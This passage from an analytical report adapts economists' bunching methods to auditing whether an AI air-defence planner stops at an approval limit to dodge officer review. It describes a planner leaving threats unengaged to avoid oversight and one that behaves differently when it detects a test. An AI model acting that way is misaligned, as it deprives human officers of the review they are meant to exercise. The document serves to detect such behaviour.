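*Discretion at the Margin* concludes that round numbers explain roughly a tenth of the clustering in Colombian procurement. The study looked for clustering among purchases exempt from the thresholds. Consulting contracts, which must go through a competition whatever their value, had no excess. Other exempt procedures had a narrow spike at exactly the threshold value and no shortage above it. Their excess was 0.4 to 1.2 times the expected count in a band, compared with 8 and 31 times where the two thresholds applied.

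The small spikes among exempt Colombian bodies arise partly because their manuals often copy the legal thresholds, which complicates any comparison with exempt units. A military unit with no limit might likewise have borrowed the number 20 from another unit's procedures. An auditor who attributed its cluster to harmless rounding would then subtract too much from the other unit's excess.

### Physical capacity

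Suppose a launcher can engage 20 objects before it runs out and takes more than six hours to reload. Every window that needed more than 20 interceptions would end at 20. With the counts from the earlier example, the pile at 20 would reach 41 windows and no window would exceed 20, as under a hard cap.

Raising the limit would reveal this cause better than lowering it. If the limit rose to 25, the pile would stay at 20 because the launcher would still run out there. If the limit fell to 15, the pile would probably move to 15 whether the cause was capacity or hugging, because the launcher would reach the limit before running out. A site with the same launcher and no limit should have the same pile at 20. Stock records are a more direct check. A launcher that began the window with 14 interceptors should run out at 14, and one that stopped at 20 with ten left had not run out.

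Battery life can also make flights cluster just below a time limit. A drone that needs approval to fly for more than 60 minutes may have a battery that lasts about 62. Cold weather shortens battery life, so a cluster caused by the battery should shift to shorter flights in winter, while the 60-minute limit stays the same all year. The charge left at landing also helps identify the cause, because a drone that lands at 59 minutes with 40 per cent of its charge did not land because its battery was running out.

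The rule's author may have chosen a limit of 20 because the launcher held 20. Launcher capacity and a deliberate response to the limit then both predict clustering at 20, and only a launcher of a different size or a change in the limit can distinguish them.

### Limits set where need already clustered

People who set limits often start by looking at past need. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, an experiment with AI coding agents. They capped the agents' use of *tokens*, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Their first rule for setting the caps failed because seven of eleven trial tasks in one group could not begin under the medium cap. They replaced it with caps at one, two and four times the number of tokens used in an attempt, which they estimated mainly from the 75th percentile in trial runs.

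A commander could likewise base a limit on past use. If large raids usually needed 18 to 20 interceptors last year, a limit of 20 would let the planner handle them and leave only exceptional raids to the officer. This year's interceptor counts would then cluster at 20 and drop sharply above it, even if the limit had no effect on the planner's choices. A density test would detect the drop and wrongly indicate manipulation.

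Clustering that has an innocent cause should appear in logs from before the limit was set, and it should stay in place when the limit moves. Checking the older logs works only if no earlier rule used the same number, because otherwise the earlier clustering may have been a response to that rule.

### The size of enemy attacks

An enemy may launch drones from trucks that carry 20 each. A raid from one truck produces a window with 20 interceptions, and a raid from two produces one with 40 if the officer approves. Few windows end at 21 to 23, so the log has a cluster at the limit and what looks like a gap above it.

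Radar tracks can distinguish this explanation from hugging. If it is correct, the tracks should show no objects that the planner left alone, and nearby sites that face the same enemy under a different limit should also have a pile at 20.

An enemy who discovers the limit may send just enough drones to exceed it. The resulting cluster of attacks would move if the limit changed, but it would lie just above the limit, and those cases would come with requests for approval.

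### Safety margins

Designers may tell a planner with a limit of 20 to stop at 18 so that a miscount or a shot already under way cannot take it past the limit. The pile at 18 would move with the limit, have a shortage above it, and be absent where no limit applied. Stopping at 18 produces the same pattern as hugging and meets its definition, but the purpose is different.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why designers might want a margin. The method trains software from past records and makes it aim for a total cost below the permitted budget. Under the study's assumptions:

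chance of exceeding the budget ≤ exp[−m² / (2 × H × C²)]

Here m is the margin left after subtracting the largest possible prediction error, H is the number of steps and C is the most that one step can add to the total. Doubling m multiplies the exponent by four, so if a margin keeps the chance of a violation below 10 per cent, doubling it keeps the chance below 0.01 per cent. The average total also stays at least m below the budget, so the software leaves part of the budget unused.

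The distance from the limit may help an auditor recognise a safety margin. If the limit is 20, a planner that engages as many drones as it can without asking for approval has no reason to stop at 18, although it might have to if it engages drones in groups. A genuine margin should also be wider where the count is less reliable, and the designers should have documented it. The best evidence is what the planner does at 18. If it asks an officer before continuing, the review simply happens earlier. If it leaves objects alone and sends no request, it bypasses the officer just as a planner that stops at 20 does.

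### Commanders who plan to their authority

A headquarters may let a junior commander approve up to 20 interceptions per window and take over any raid that looks likely to need more. The junior commander's log will then show many windows near 20 and very few above it. If the headquarters changed the limit, the cluster would move with it, because the junior commander would be left with larger or smaller raids.

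The missing raids would be in the headquarters' own log, so combining the two logs should fill the gap if both use the same unit of count. If the planner had left objects alone, the gap would remain, because those interceptions never happened.

Commanders may also design operations to fit the authority they have. *Discretion at the Margin* suggests that Colombian buyers use the threshold as a convenient figure for their budgets, and a commander might similarly plan a defence around a limit of 20 interceptions. Some rules are partly intended to make people finish just within the limit, such as the four-hour target for patients in English emergency departments. But a commander who divides a sector between two planners might be relieving an overloaded one or avoiding review. The logs would look alike, so the auditor would need the orders and the commander's reasons to tell them apart.

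### Optimisers that use their full allowance

Software that maximises something under a limit will often stop exactly at the limit. Suppose a planner's loss is (23 − x)², where x is the number of interceptions. Without a limit, it would make 23. Under a limit of L = 20, the best permitted choice is 20, while a limit of 25 would have no effect.

The mathematical condition that covers both cases is *complementary slackness*:

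λ × (L − x) = 0

The first factor, λ, is the *shadow price*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best result would improve if the constraint were relaxed. The second factor is the unused allowance. With L = 20, the planner uses the whole allowance and λ is 2 × (23 − 20) = 6. With L = 25, it leaves two interceptions unused and λ is zero. λ cannot be positive while some of the allowance is unused, because a planner that gained from further interceptions would make them.

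The same condition applies to *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that, at the best solution to a problem with several constraints, each constraint is either met exactly or could be relaxed slightly without improving the result. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the best unrestricted strategy breaks the limit, every best permitted strategy sits exactly at the limit.

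The proof assumes that the best permitted strategy leaves some of the budget unused. Mixing in a small enough amount of the unrestricted strategy would raise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit, so the original strategy cannot have been the best.

### Why a limit on the average leaves no pile

Fan and colleagues' result is about the average cost, and a strategy can meet a limit on the average without any run ending near that limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of 100 runs, where 90 cost nothing and ten cost 100 each. The average is 10, well within a limit of 25, but no run costs close to 25. Similarly, a limit of 20 interceptions on average would not create a pile at 20. The explanation works only when the limit applies to each window separately.

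In practice, training also misses the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on simulated robot navigation, with average cost limited to 25. Average costs ranged from 19 to 87, and only one of the nine combinations of method and task stayed under the limit. In the worst tenth of runs, costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Fan and colleagues found the opposite error on a similar task, where two existing methods settled well below the limit and only their own stayed near it.

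Language models provide some evidence that behaviour shifts when a limit moves. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems under average budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per answer. During training, the average length settled near each budget. On four benchmarks afterwards, the average length rose with the training budget, but not one for one, from 1,643 tokens for the smallest budget to 2,462 for the largest.

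The model's token use depended heavily on the task. With the largest budget, it averaged 3,976 tokens on a hard competition set and 1,556 on an easier one. A planner that learned to stay near a limit in training could likewise drift away from it when real raids are harder than those it trained on.

LACONIC's penalty is in effect a kink, because it is zero for answers within the budget and rises by the same amount with each token over it. Individual answers could therefore bunch at the budget, but averages cannot show whether they did.

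The least suspicious explanation for a planner's clustering is that its designers gave it a fixed limit of 20 and no way to request approval. Such a planner would produce the same pattern as a hard cap and never request approval, whereas a planner that avoids the approval delay would still request approval for the largest raids. The absence of any requests would therefore suggest that the planner lacked the option rather than chose not to use it. Leaving out that option would still be a serious design fault if officers were supposed to handle the largest raids.

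Optimisation is not always an innocent explanation. The planner that stops at 20 to avoid a delay is also optimising, with the officer's review as one of the penalties. An auditor has to find out what the designers rewarded and penalised.

### Enforcement that creates its own pile

A mechanism that blocks actions can cause clustering near a limit even when the software has no information about the limit. Nabi and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of blocking from the effect of having that information. Their agents repaired faulty programs under an enforced cap of 1,532 tokens, with 544 runs in each condition.

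| What the agent's instructions contained | Runs that the cap ended |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cap | 253 |
| An unrelated sentence of similar length | 214 |
| The size of the cap | 229 |

The cap ended 47 per cent of runs by agents that had no information about it and so could not have been aiming for it. Stating the cap lowered the figure to 42 per cent, but adding an unrelated sentence lowered it further, to 39 per cent.

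Another group of agents had a cap of 1,532 tokens stated in their instructions, but nobody enforced it. They used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the cap, compared with 10,088 for agents whose instructions stated no cap. Restraint may explain little of this small difference. Both groups also had an undisclosed safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which ended 121 runs in the group with the stated cap and 136 in the other. Fifteen fewer runs of nearly 40,000 tokens would lower the average by about 1,100, more than the difference of 807.

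Nabi and colleagues studied budgets rather than bunching, but their results suggest that, in an audit, a pile under an enforced limit is weak evidence of hugging, even if the software had the limit in its instructions. This inference has clear weaknesses. The experiment used two fairly small open models, and the researchers warn that more advanced ones may respond differently to a stated budget. They also point out that agents find it hard to estimate their token use but could count actions exactly. A planner can count interceptions, so a stated limit of 20 might influence it much more.

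The cluster may also lie below the limit instead of at it. The system ended a run when the next step might not fit, and runs under the undisclosed cap averaged 630 tokens, less than half the amount allowed. If a launcher blocked any four-shot burst that would take its total past 20, such bursts would stop with the total at 17, 18, 19 or 20. An auditor could mistake this spread for a safety margin or for an imprecise attempt to stay close to the limit.

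Less capable software may hit the cap more often. The smaller of the two models solved 11 per cent of its tasks without a cap. With a cap, it solved none and ran out of budget in all 108 runs. Similarly, a planner that wastes shots would show more clustering near the limit than an efficient one, even if neither responds to the limit.

Software can also reach a cap because it underestimates how much it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate how much more of their budget they would need in four kinds of task, from puzzles to managing a warehouse. In all 20 pairings of model and task, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. A planner with the same bias might use its 20 interceptions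 early and be blocked from making more while dangerous objects were still arriving.

A blocked 21st attempt is the clearest sign of this cause. The cluster would move if the block moved, and no cases would appear above the block. At a site with the same planner but no block, the cluster would disappear.

### Checks that come too late

Some controls count an action only after it happens, which puts cases above the limit. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets. The incidents came from public reports about 21 software projects and had many causes, including agents that repeated failed steps and software with no spending limit. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the collection cannot show how common they are.

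Khan also tested several controls on an agent that kept retrying a task. Two tracked spending but checked it only after each call to the language model, and both let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. A control that refused any call that might exceed the cap prevented overspending in all 30. The runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but should not be counted as 30 independent observations.

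If a planner fires at three drones at a time and the launcher checks the total afterwards, the count for a window can go from 18 to 21. Counts would then cluster at 21, just over the limit of 20, and an auditor who looked only at 20 would miss the cluster.

Several agents that share a budget can also pass the same check at once. In another of Khan's tests, three agents each checked a cap of 60 units before any had recorded its spending. In all 30 trials, each agent spent 23, for a total of 69. A lock that made the agents check and reserve money one at a time prevented the overrun. In the same way, three launchers that each read a total of 19 and fire once would end the window at 22.

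Late checks can also hide clustering just below a limit, because the extra cases fill the gap that a planner would otherwise leave above it. The sign of late checks is a group of windows that exceed the limit without approval, never by more than one burst or one shot per launcher.

### Causes and their traces

The innocent causes that depend on the limit mostly look the same as hugging in the first three traces below. To rule them out, an auditor needs the records in the last column or a comparison that changes one cause at a time.

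| Cause | Does the pile move with the limit? | Is there a gap above? | Is there a pile where no limit applies? | Other trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging to avoid approval | Yes | Yes, but the largest raids go ahead | No | Objects left alone without a request |
| Round numbers | No | Shortage on both sides | Yes | Piles at 10 and 30 |
| Physical capacity | Not when the limit rises | Nothing above capacity | Yes, with the same equipment | Empty launcher or battery |
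| Limit set to match need | No | Only if there was one before | Yes, in older logs | Pile older than the rule |
| Size of enemy attacks | Not unless the enemy adapts | Possibly | Yes, with the same enemy | As many objects on radar as interceptions |
| Safety margin | Yes, at a set distance | Yes | No | Written margin; requests sent early |
| Planning to authority | Yes | Yes, in the unit's own log | No | Larger raids in the headquarters' log |
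| Optimiser without an approval option | Yes | Nothing above the limit | No | No requests even in the largest raids |
| Automatic block | Yes | Nothing above the limit | No | Blocked attempts |
| Late check | Yes, but just above it | No | No | Small overruns without approval |

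## Designs that separate avoidance from operational need

An auditor with only one planner's log has to guess how many windows would have ended at 20 interceptions without the limit. Better designs estimate that number from other evidence, such as the same planner under another limit, other planners, or a second run of the same software. In the basic comparison, which economists call *difference-in-bunching*, they measure clustering at the same value in two periods or groups, only one of which has a limit there, and attribute only the difference to the limit.

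### Colombian thresholds that move every January

Public procurement in Colombia suits this design unusually well. Each agency has two thresholds for the estimated value of a purchase. It can use a quick procedure, with a five-day invitation and an award to the lowest price, for purchases up to the lower threshold. An open tender with a public hearing is the default above the upper one. The law sets the upper threshold at 280 to 1,000 monthly minimum wages, depending on the agency's budget, and the lower one at a tenth of that.

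The government resets the minimum wage every January, so the thresholds rise too. The yearly increase ranged from 3.5 to 23 per cent between 2010 and 2026. For agencies with the smallest budgets, the lower threshold went from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025. Spikes caused by the threshold should therefore move each January, unlike spikes caused by round numbers such as 35 million.

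*Discretion at the Margin* matched 512,237 competitive purchases to the threshold that applied to each agency in that year. It found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the lower threshold, which was 86 per cent of all purchases within 5 per cent below it. The excess just below the upper threshold was 3,157, or 63 per cent. The excess at the lower threshold ranged from 42,447 to 58,917 across 80 combinations of settings. The standard errors were about five times larger after allowing for habits that agencies of similar size might share in a given year, but both results were still about five standard errors from zero.

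The spike moved with the threshold. At the correct values, the study estimated clustering at 31 times the expected count in a bin at the lower threshold and 8 times at the upper one. At the previous year's values, the estimates were −1.3 and −0.6 times. The negative estimates probably arise because the real spike then fell among the purchases treated as unaffected and pulled the fitted curve up. Agencies also clustered at the threshold for their own budget group but not at those for other groups.

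For 93 per cent of the sample, the study took the threshold from the agency's own declaration, a weakness that a military audit could share. The study checked these declarations against the amounts in the law. In the small subset where the threshold came from budget records, the relative excess at the lower threshold was 19 instead of about 31. If a unit reported a limit of 25 when its orders set it at 20, a real cluster just below 20 could appear unrelated to the limit, so the auditor should take limits from the orders.

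### Before and after the limit moves

Suppose a headquarters raises one planner's limit from 20 to 25 at the start of the second year and leaves another planner's limit at 20. The table shows invented counts of windows that end at exactly 20.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rises to 25 | 31 | 13 | −18 |
| Limit stays at 20 | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The second planner's count fell by 6 although its limit did not change, perhaps because there were fewer large raids. If the first planner's count would also have fallen by 6 without the higher limit, the higher limit accounts for the other 12 windows of its decline.

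One pair of planners is too few to be sure. If the windows are independent, chance typically changes the result by about 10, the square root of the sum of the four counts. With 16 similar pairs, the expected difference would be 192 and the chance variation about 40. Large raids that affect many planners at once would make the uncertainty greater than this.

The design assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no limit had moved. That is plausible in Colombia, where no agency chooses when the minimum wage rises. But a commander may raise a limit because intelligence analysts predict larger raids. Setting the dates in advance, or choosing by lot which planners get the new limit first, would avoid this problem.

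People can also act before a rule changes. Colombia bans most direct contracting for about four months before a presidential election, and *Discretion at the Margin* found that direct contracts were 209 per cent above their usual level in the last two weeks before the ban. An auditor should leave out the periods closest to a change in the limit and check whether the result depends on them.

A second example is a Chinese health insurance scheme that stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's eligible spending for the year reached 600 yuan. The scheme raised this cap to 800 yuan between 2011 and 2012. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* used about 40 million visits to show that the spike moved with the cap. The study estimated that the patients who cut back the most to stay at the cap reduced their spending by 174 yuan. The same calculation at the old 600-yuan cap in 2012 gave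 1 yuan.

### Other units at the same values

An auditor can also compare planners who have a limit of 20 with planners who have a much higher limit over the same period. In the earlier example of 40 planners, 420 windows ended at 20, and a fitted curve predicted 195. Suppose a second group with a limit of 40 has 150 windows at 20, and at counts well away from 20 it has three quarters as many windows as the first group. The first group would then be expected to have 150 / 0.75 = 200 windows at 20, so its excess is 220, close to the 225 estimated from the curve.

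If the second group had 300 windows at 20, the expected number would be 400 and the excess only 20. The comparison would then show, as a fitted curve could not, that most of the cluster came from something both groups shared, such as an enemy that sends drones in groups of 20.

*Discretion at the Margin* made the same comparison with agencies that had larger budgets and therefore higher thresholds. It could not use agencies with lower thresholds, because the gap above a lower threshold would distort the comparison. For the two groups with the smallest budgets, the comparison gave an excess of 41,165 at the lower threshold, while a fitted curve gave 34,223. At the upper threshold, the comparison gave 2,569 and the fitted curve gave 2,093.

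Units with higher limits probably face larger raids, so their distribution may differ for reasons unrelated to the limit. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* allows the groups to differ in the level and slope of their distributions, which the analyst can estimate from cases below the threshold. After adjusting for those differences, the distributions must have the same shape near the threshold, apart from any effect of the limit. This assumption fails if only one group would have had a bump there anyway, for example because only the planners with a limit of 20 were within reach of the enemy's smaller trucks.

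The auditor can partially test whether the groups are comparable by checking that the adjusted difference between them is flat below the limit. If it is not, the groups are probably too different to compare. The auditor can also repeat the estimate with another comparison group and see whether the answer changes.

### Placebo limits

Chile abolished one of its procurement thresholds in 2024, which made the old value a particularly good placebo limit. *Discretion at the Margin* found 1,017 excess tenders below that threshold while it existed and −49 (standard error 31) afterwards.

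An auditor could run the same estimate at many values and check whether the estimate at 20 is unusually large. Suppose a planner's counts run from 10 to 35. The real spike and gap would affect tests at 17 to 26, which leaves 16 placebo values. If every value were equally likely to produce the largest estimate, 20 would rank first by chance one time in 17, or about 6 per cent. Even if 20 ranked first, the result would therefore not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Pooling planners with different limits would provide more comparisons.

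The placebo values also have to be as attractive as the limit for reasons unrelated to it. Finding no cluster at 27 does not rule out rounding at 20, because few people would round to 27. Better placebos are 10 and 30, or 20 itself when the limit is elsewhere. But people can keep habits they formed under an old limit, so a cluster at a former limit does not prove that the original cluster was unrelated to avoidance.

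### Where the missing purchases went

Using agencies with higher thresholds as the comparison, *Discretion at the Margin* found that Colombian buyers made 39,691 more purchases than expected below the lower threshold, but only 12,327 fewer between that threshold and 1.5 times its value. The shortfall was therefore 31 per cent of the excess. The two would be equal if buyers had only trimmed purchases from slightly above the threshold. The shortfall was also 31 per cent of the excess for local governments, and 44 per cent for national agencies. At the upper threshold, it was 80 per cent.

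Over half of the excess at the lower threshold must therefore come from elsewhere, assuming no purchases are missing beyond 1.5 times the threshold. Buyers might have split larger purchases or moved purchases from other routes, such as direct contracting, because the quick procedure was easy to use.

To test for splitting, the study counted how often the same agency made another purchase of the same type of product within 45 days. This was no more common for purchases just below the threshold than for those far from it. Another purchase from the same supplier was slightly more common just below the threshold, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2 per cent. Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the excess. The study did not measure how many of the excess purchases arose in other ways.

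If each strike is limited to 10 munitions, an auditor could run the same test by checking whether strikes with 9 or 10 munitions are more likely than smaller ones to be followed by a second strike on the same target within six hours. Checking whether the two strikes together exceed 10 would be much less useful, because after a strike with 9 or 10 munitions, almost any second strike takes the total over the limit.

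The third explanation, a switch from another route, could also apply to military units. If strikes under the limit need fewer signatures, a unit might carry out several of them instead of requesting one planned operation through headquarters. That operation would then be missing from the headquarters' log rather than from the values just above 10. This cannot happen with six-hour windows, because a year always has 1,460 of them, so every extra window at 20 must be missing at some other count.

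### Outcomes of clustered cases

Colombian purchases that clustered below the upper threshold attracted an average of 3.52 bidders, compared with 6.97 for purchases just above it. Their discounts were also smaller, at 4.6 per cent of the estimated value rather than 8.7 per cent. But they had only 0.20 fewer bidders than ordinary purchases of the same value, a difference well within the margin of error.

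Comparing the clustered purchases with those just above the threshold shows roughly what a more demanding procedure would have achieved, and here it seems to attract about twice as many bidders. Comparing them with ordinary purchases of the same value shows whether they are unusual. They had a similar number of bidders, but their contracts were 9.8 percentage points more likely to grow after the award. About 46 per cent ended above the threshold they had avoided.

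Nobody can tell which individual purchases belong to the excess, so the study calculated their average indirectly, with a method that Diamond and Persson developed for school tests. In its simplest form:

average for the excess cases = (recorded cases × their average − expected cases × normal average) / excess cases

Suppose the planner leaves an average of 1.2 threatening objects alone in the 31 windows that end at 20, and 0.2 in windows that end at 18 or 19. If 12 of the 31 would have ended at 20 anyway and resemble those at 18 and 19, the other 19 average (31 × 1.2 − 12 × 0.2) / 19 ≈ 1.8. That would be strong evidence against the explanation that raids just happened to contain 20 objects, because the planner would then have had no objects left over to ignore.

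The auditor could then compare damage in these windows with damage in windows where an officer approved more interceptions. That comparison would be less reliable, because the planner may request approval only for the most dangerous raids. Buyers in the Colombian study similarly chose which purchases to keep below the threshold, so the study calls its comparisons descriptive.

At a kink, cases above the threshold are an even worse comparison because the stronger disincentive affects all of them. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* therefore used patients in another scheme, with far higher caps, to estimate what would have happened without the kink. Patients who would have spent well past the cap made an average of 6.7 visits a year instead of 15.7. Researchers could not have estimated this reduction from the size of the spike alone.

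### Police officers who never reduce a speed

Florida's speeding fines rise by about $75 when a driver goes 10 miles per hour over the limit instead of 9. Police officers usually see the driver's speed on radar but can write a lower speed on the ticket. According to Econofact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), over 30 per cent of the state highway patrol's tickets were for exactly 9 miles per hour over, and less than 1 per cent were for 8 or 10.

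Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used 1,142,628 of these tickets, written by 1,591 officers, to study racial discrimination. The tickets did not record drivers' true speeds. But 33 per cent of the officers wrote fewer than 2 per cent of their tickets at 9 mph over the limit, so Goncalves and Mello treated the speeds on those officers' tickets as accurate. They compared these tickets with lenient officers' tickets from the same place and period to find which speeds the lenient officers had reduced. Lenient officers were about 6 percentage points more likely to write the lower speed for white drivers than for Black and Hispanic drivers.

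The design assumes that lenient and strict officers stop similar drivers. This was false before adjusting for place and time, because some groups of drivers tended to travel where officers were stricter. After the adjustment, drivers' characteristics no longer predicted whether they met a lenient officer, and the two groups of officers wrote about the same number of tickets a day. Officers who moved to another county remained about as lenient, which suggests that the clustering came from the officers rather than the roads.

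Two problems remained. Ticketed minority drivers were going slightly faster, and the data left out drivers who got only a warning. In the online appendix to the published study, Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate that differences in speed explain 11 per cent of the racial gap. Correcting for differences in how often officers wrote tickets did not change the result. In the study itself, they estimate that 42 per cent of officers discriminate.

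An auditor could use the same idea if 40 units have the same planner and limit but different commanders. Units with no cluster at 20 would show the distribution when nobody responds to the limit, provided they face similar raids. If only some commanders' units cluster, the auditor should compare the commanders' settings. If the cluster appears in all units after a software update, the update is the more likely cause.

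Choosing comparison units because they have no cluster can create a false excess in the other units, though. Suppose no unit responds to the limit and each is expected to have 12 windows at 20. By chance, about a quarter will have nine or fewer. If the auditor picks those units for comparison, their average will be just under 8, and the others will seem to have an excess. The auditor can avoid this by choosing units from the first year's log and comparing them in the second year. The problem is smaller in Florida, where officers typically wrote hundreds of tickets.

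When each unit has few cases, a model can pool information across units. Kubota and Sugasawa (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation*, treat the cases near a threshold as a mixture of those that responded to it and those that did not. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 to 300 cases, pooling reduced the average error in each group's estimated response from 1.79 to 0.37 when clustering was sparse. But intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time did so only 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent in another scenario. Pooling also moves the estimates for unusual groups towards the average, which could hide a unit that behaves differently.

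### Running the planner again

An auditor can run a software planner through the same recorded raid many times, with and without the limit, whereas a tax office cannot rerun a taxpayer's year without the tax threshold. The auditor can therefore observe much of what they would have to infer under the earlier designs.

The auditor first loads the exact software version, its settings, the radar tracks and the stock of interceptors at the start of each window, then replays the window under the original limit. If the planner's decisions differ from those in the log, either some input is missing or the planner makes random choices. The auditor must find any missing input before continuing the test, and must replay each window many times if the planner makes random choices.

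Next, the auditor changes one setting at a time, by raising the limit to 25, removing it, or making approval faster. In the notch example, waiting for approval carried a penalty of 8, and the planner left up to three objects alone to avoid it. The table shows what the same planner would do in the 31 windows that originally ended at 20 if an officer approved every request.

| Setting in the replay | Windows still at 20 | Windows above 20 |
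|---|---|---|
| Original limit and wait | 31 | 0 |
| Limit raised to 25 | 12 | 19 |
| Limit of 20, penalty for waiting cut to 1 | 20 | 11 |
| Limit of 20, immediate approval | 12 | 19 |

The replay identifies the 19 windows that the limit changed, while a bunching estimate cannot identify individual windows. The replay also separates the effect of the limit's value from the effect of waiting for approval. If a higher limit made a difference but immediate approval did not, the planner would be responding to something other than the delay. For example, the planner might have a safety margin or no way to request approval.

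Another version leaves the limit in force but removes it from the planner's instructions. If the planner then keeps attempting a 21st interception and the launcher blocks it, the planner had been stopping at 20 because of the instruction. If the planner uses a language model, the auditor should also test the effect of an unrelated sentence of similar length, because such a sentence affected Nabi and colleagues' coding agents more than the stated budget did.

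### Why a replay can mislead

Enemies in a recording do not react to what the planner does. If the planner shoots down a 21st drone in the replay, the simulator can remove that drone, but it cannot show whether the attackers would have cancelled the next wave or sent a larger one. A replay is more trustworthy for drones already in the air than for what their commanders would have done hours later.

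Early shots also change later situations. An extra interception at 02:00 in the replay leaves one fewer interceptor at 05:00, so the replay diverges from the record. One remedy is to reset the replay to the recorded situation before every decision and compare only the planner's next action under each limit. This keeps the inputs realistic but misses plans that span several shots, such as saving interceptors for the end of a window.

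If the planner ran under a limit of 20 interceptions, its log may contain no situations in which it made a 23rd. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps audit blind spots and point out that collecting more logs under the same behaviour cannot fill them. Their method adds a small number of trials aimed at situations that the audited software would often meet but the logs rarely cover.

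Li and colleagues tested this on simulated driving with real traffic records. They used logs from human drivers to estimate the average safety score of an AI driver. With 1,000 logged trips, the typical error was 0.038. Adding 50 trials of the AI driver reduced it to 0.023, or to 0.011 if the trials were targeted. With 500 logged trips and 100 trials, however, simply running the AI driver was slightly more accurate. The method also assumes that the surroundings follow the same rules in the logs and the trials. An enemy that changes tactics when the defence changes would break this assumption.

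The planner may also behave differently in a test. Old dates, missing sensor noise or an unusual instruction such as "no limit" could distinguish a replay from combat, and a planner that had learned to use such cues might avoid approval in combat but not during a test. A replay that matches the log under the original limit is some evidence against this, but replays with a different limit may contain different cues. Running a second copy of the planner on live data, with a higher limit and no connection to the launcher, reduces the risk. The second copy receives real inputs, although they still reflect what the first copy does.

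Finally, a replay keeps the commander's settings. If a commander told the planner to ignore slow drones after the 18th interception to avoid requests, raising the limit in the replay would not change that instruction. The cluster would remain, and the auditor might wrongly clear the whole unit. Replaying the same raids with another unit's settings would show the instruction's effect.

### What each design can rule out

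The table assumes that the comparison groups are similar and the replay inputs are accurate. "Yes" means the design can distinguish the innocent cause from a response to the limit.

| Innocent cause | Limit moves up | Units with higher limits | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | Yes | Yes, unless they copied the number | Yes |
| Physical capacity | Yes | Yes, with the same equipment | Yes |
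| Usual size of raids, or a limit set to match it | Yes, unless the enemy adapts | Yes, with the same enemy | Yes |
| Automatic block | No | No | Yes, with the block off |
| Headquarters takes over larger raids | No | No | Yes |
| Safety margin | No | No | Partly |
| No option to request approval | No | No | Partly |

Placebo limits mainly help rule out clustering caused by round numbers. Comparing commanders or software versions shows which of them the clustering comes from, but a commander who stays below the limit as a safety margin can look the same as one who does so to avoid review.

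A replay can help distinguish the last two causes by changing the condition that should affect each. If the auditor makes the planner's count of its own shots less reliable, a genuine safety margin should widen. If the auditor shortens the wait for approval, a planner that avoids the wait should leave fewer objects alone, while one that cannot request approval should behave as before.

None of these designs can establish motive, because even a replay cannot show why someone gave the planner a high penalty for waiting.

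## What threshold tests have found in operational and military records

### Spanish firms that avoid closer scrutiny

Spanish firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue pay the same tax rates and file the same paperwork as smaller firms, but a special unit of the tax authority monitors them. The unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average. Crossing the threshold therefore brings closer scrutiny but no extra tax, much as a 21st interception brings the planner's decisions before an officer. This is probably the closest match to an approval limit among the civilian thresholds that economists have studied.

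In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined accounts that firms filed between 1995 and 2007, when the €6 million revenue threshold did not change. The data covered about 80 per cent of firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million. Using the standard procedure for notches, they found a clear excess of firms just below the threshold. Firms reduced their reported revenue by an average of about €94,000, or 1.6 per cent, but this average includes firms that did not respond to the threshold.

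The firms that responded reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less. The lower figure uses Kleven and Waseem's correction for frictions and implies that about 34 per cent of the firms with a reason to move below €6 million did so. The higher figure is the distance from €6 million to the point above it where the recorded distribution rejoins the fitted curve.

The response was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute this to the paper trail left by sales to other businesses, which gives additional auditors more to check and makes them more likely to find something.

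A military auditor could look for the same pattern by comparing a sector where officers refuse many requests with one where they refuse almost none. A planner that avoids review is more likely to stop at 20 interceptions in the first sector, while a launcher that holds 20 interceptors produces the same cluster in both. The auditor would have to leave out windows that ended with a refused request.

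Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also tested whether firms had sold less or only reported less, using spending on materials and wages as shares of revenue. If productive firms had held back output to stay below the threshold, both shares should be lower just below it and rise above it. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply. A real cut in output cannot explain this pattern on its own. The pattern fits firms that hide some sales, overstate purchases and understate wages.

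In *Size-Dependent Policies and Firm Behavior*, a dissertation partly written with Lopez-Rodriguez, Almunia Candela (2013) likewise concluded that firms mostly changed their reports rather than their production. The clustering was stronger in the boom years from 1999 to 2007 than in the recession that followed. An audit of military records from a quiet year could similarly miss avoidance that appears when attacks are frequent.

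A planner can run an equivalent check with stock records. If windows recorded at 20 use as many interceptors as windows at 22 or 23 usually do, somebody has probably lowered the count.

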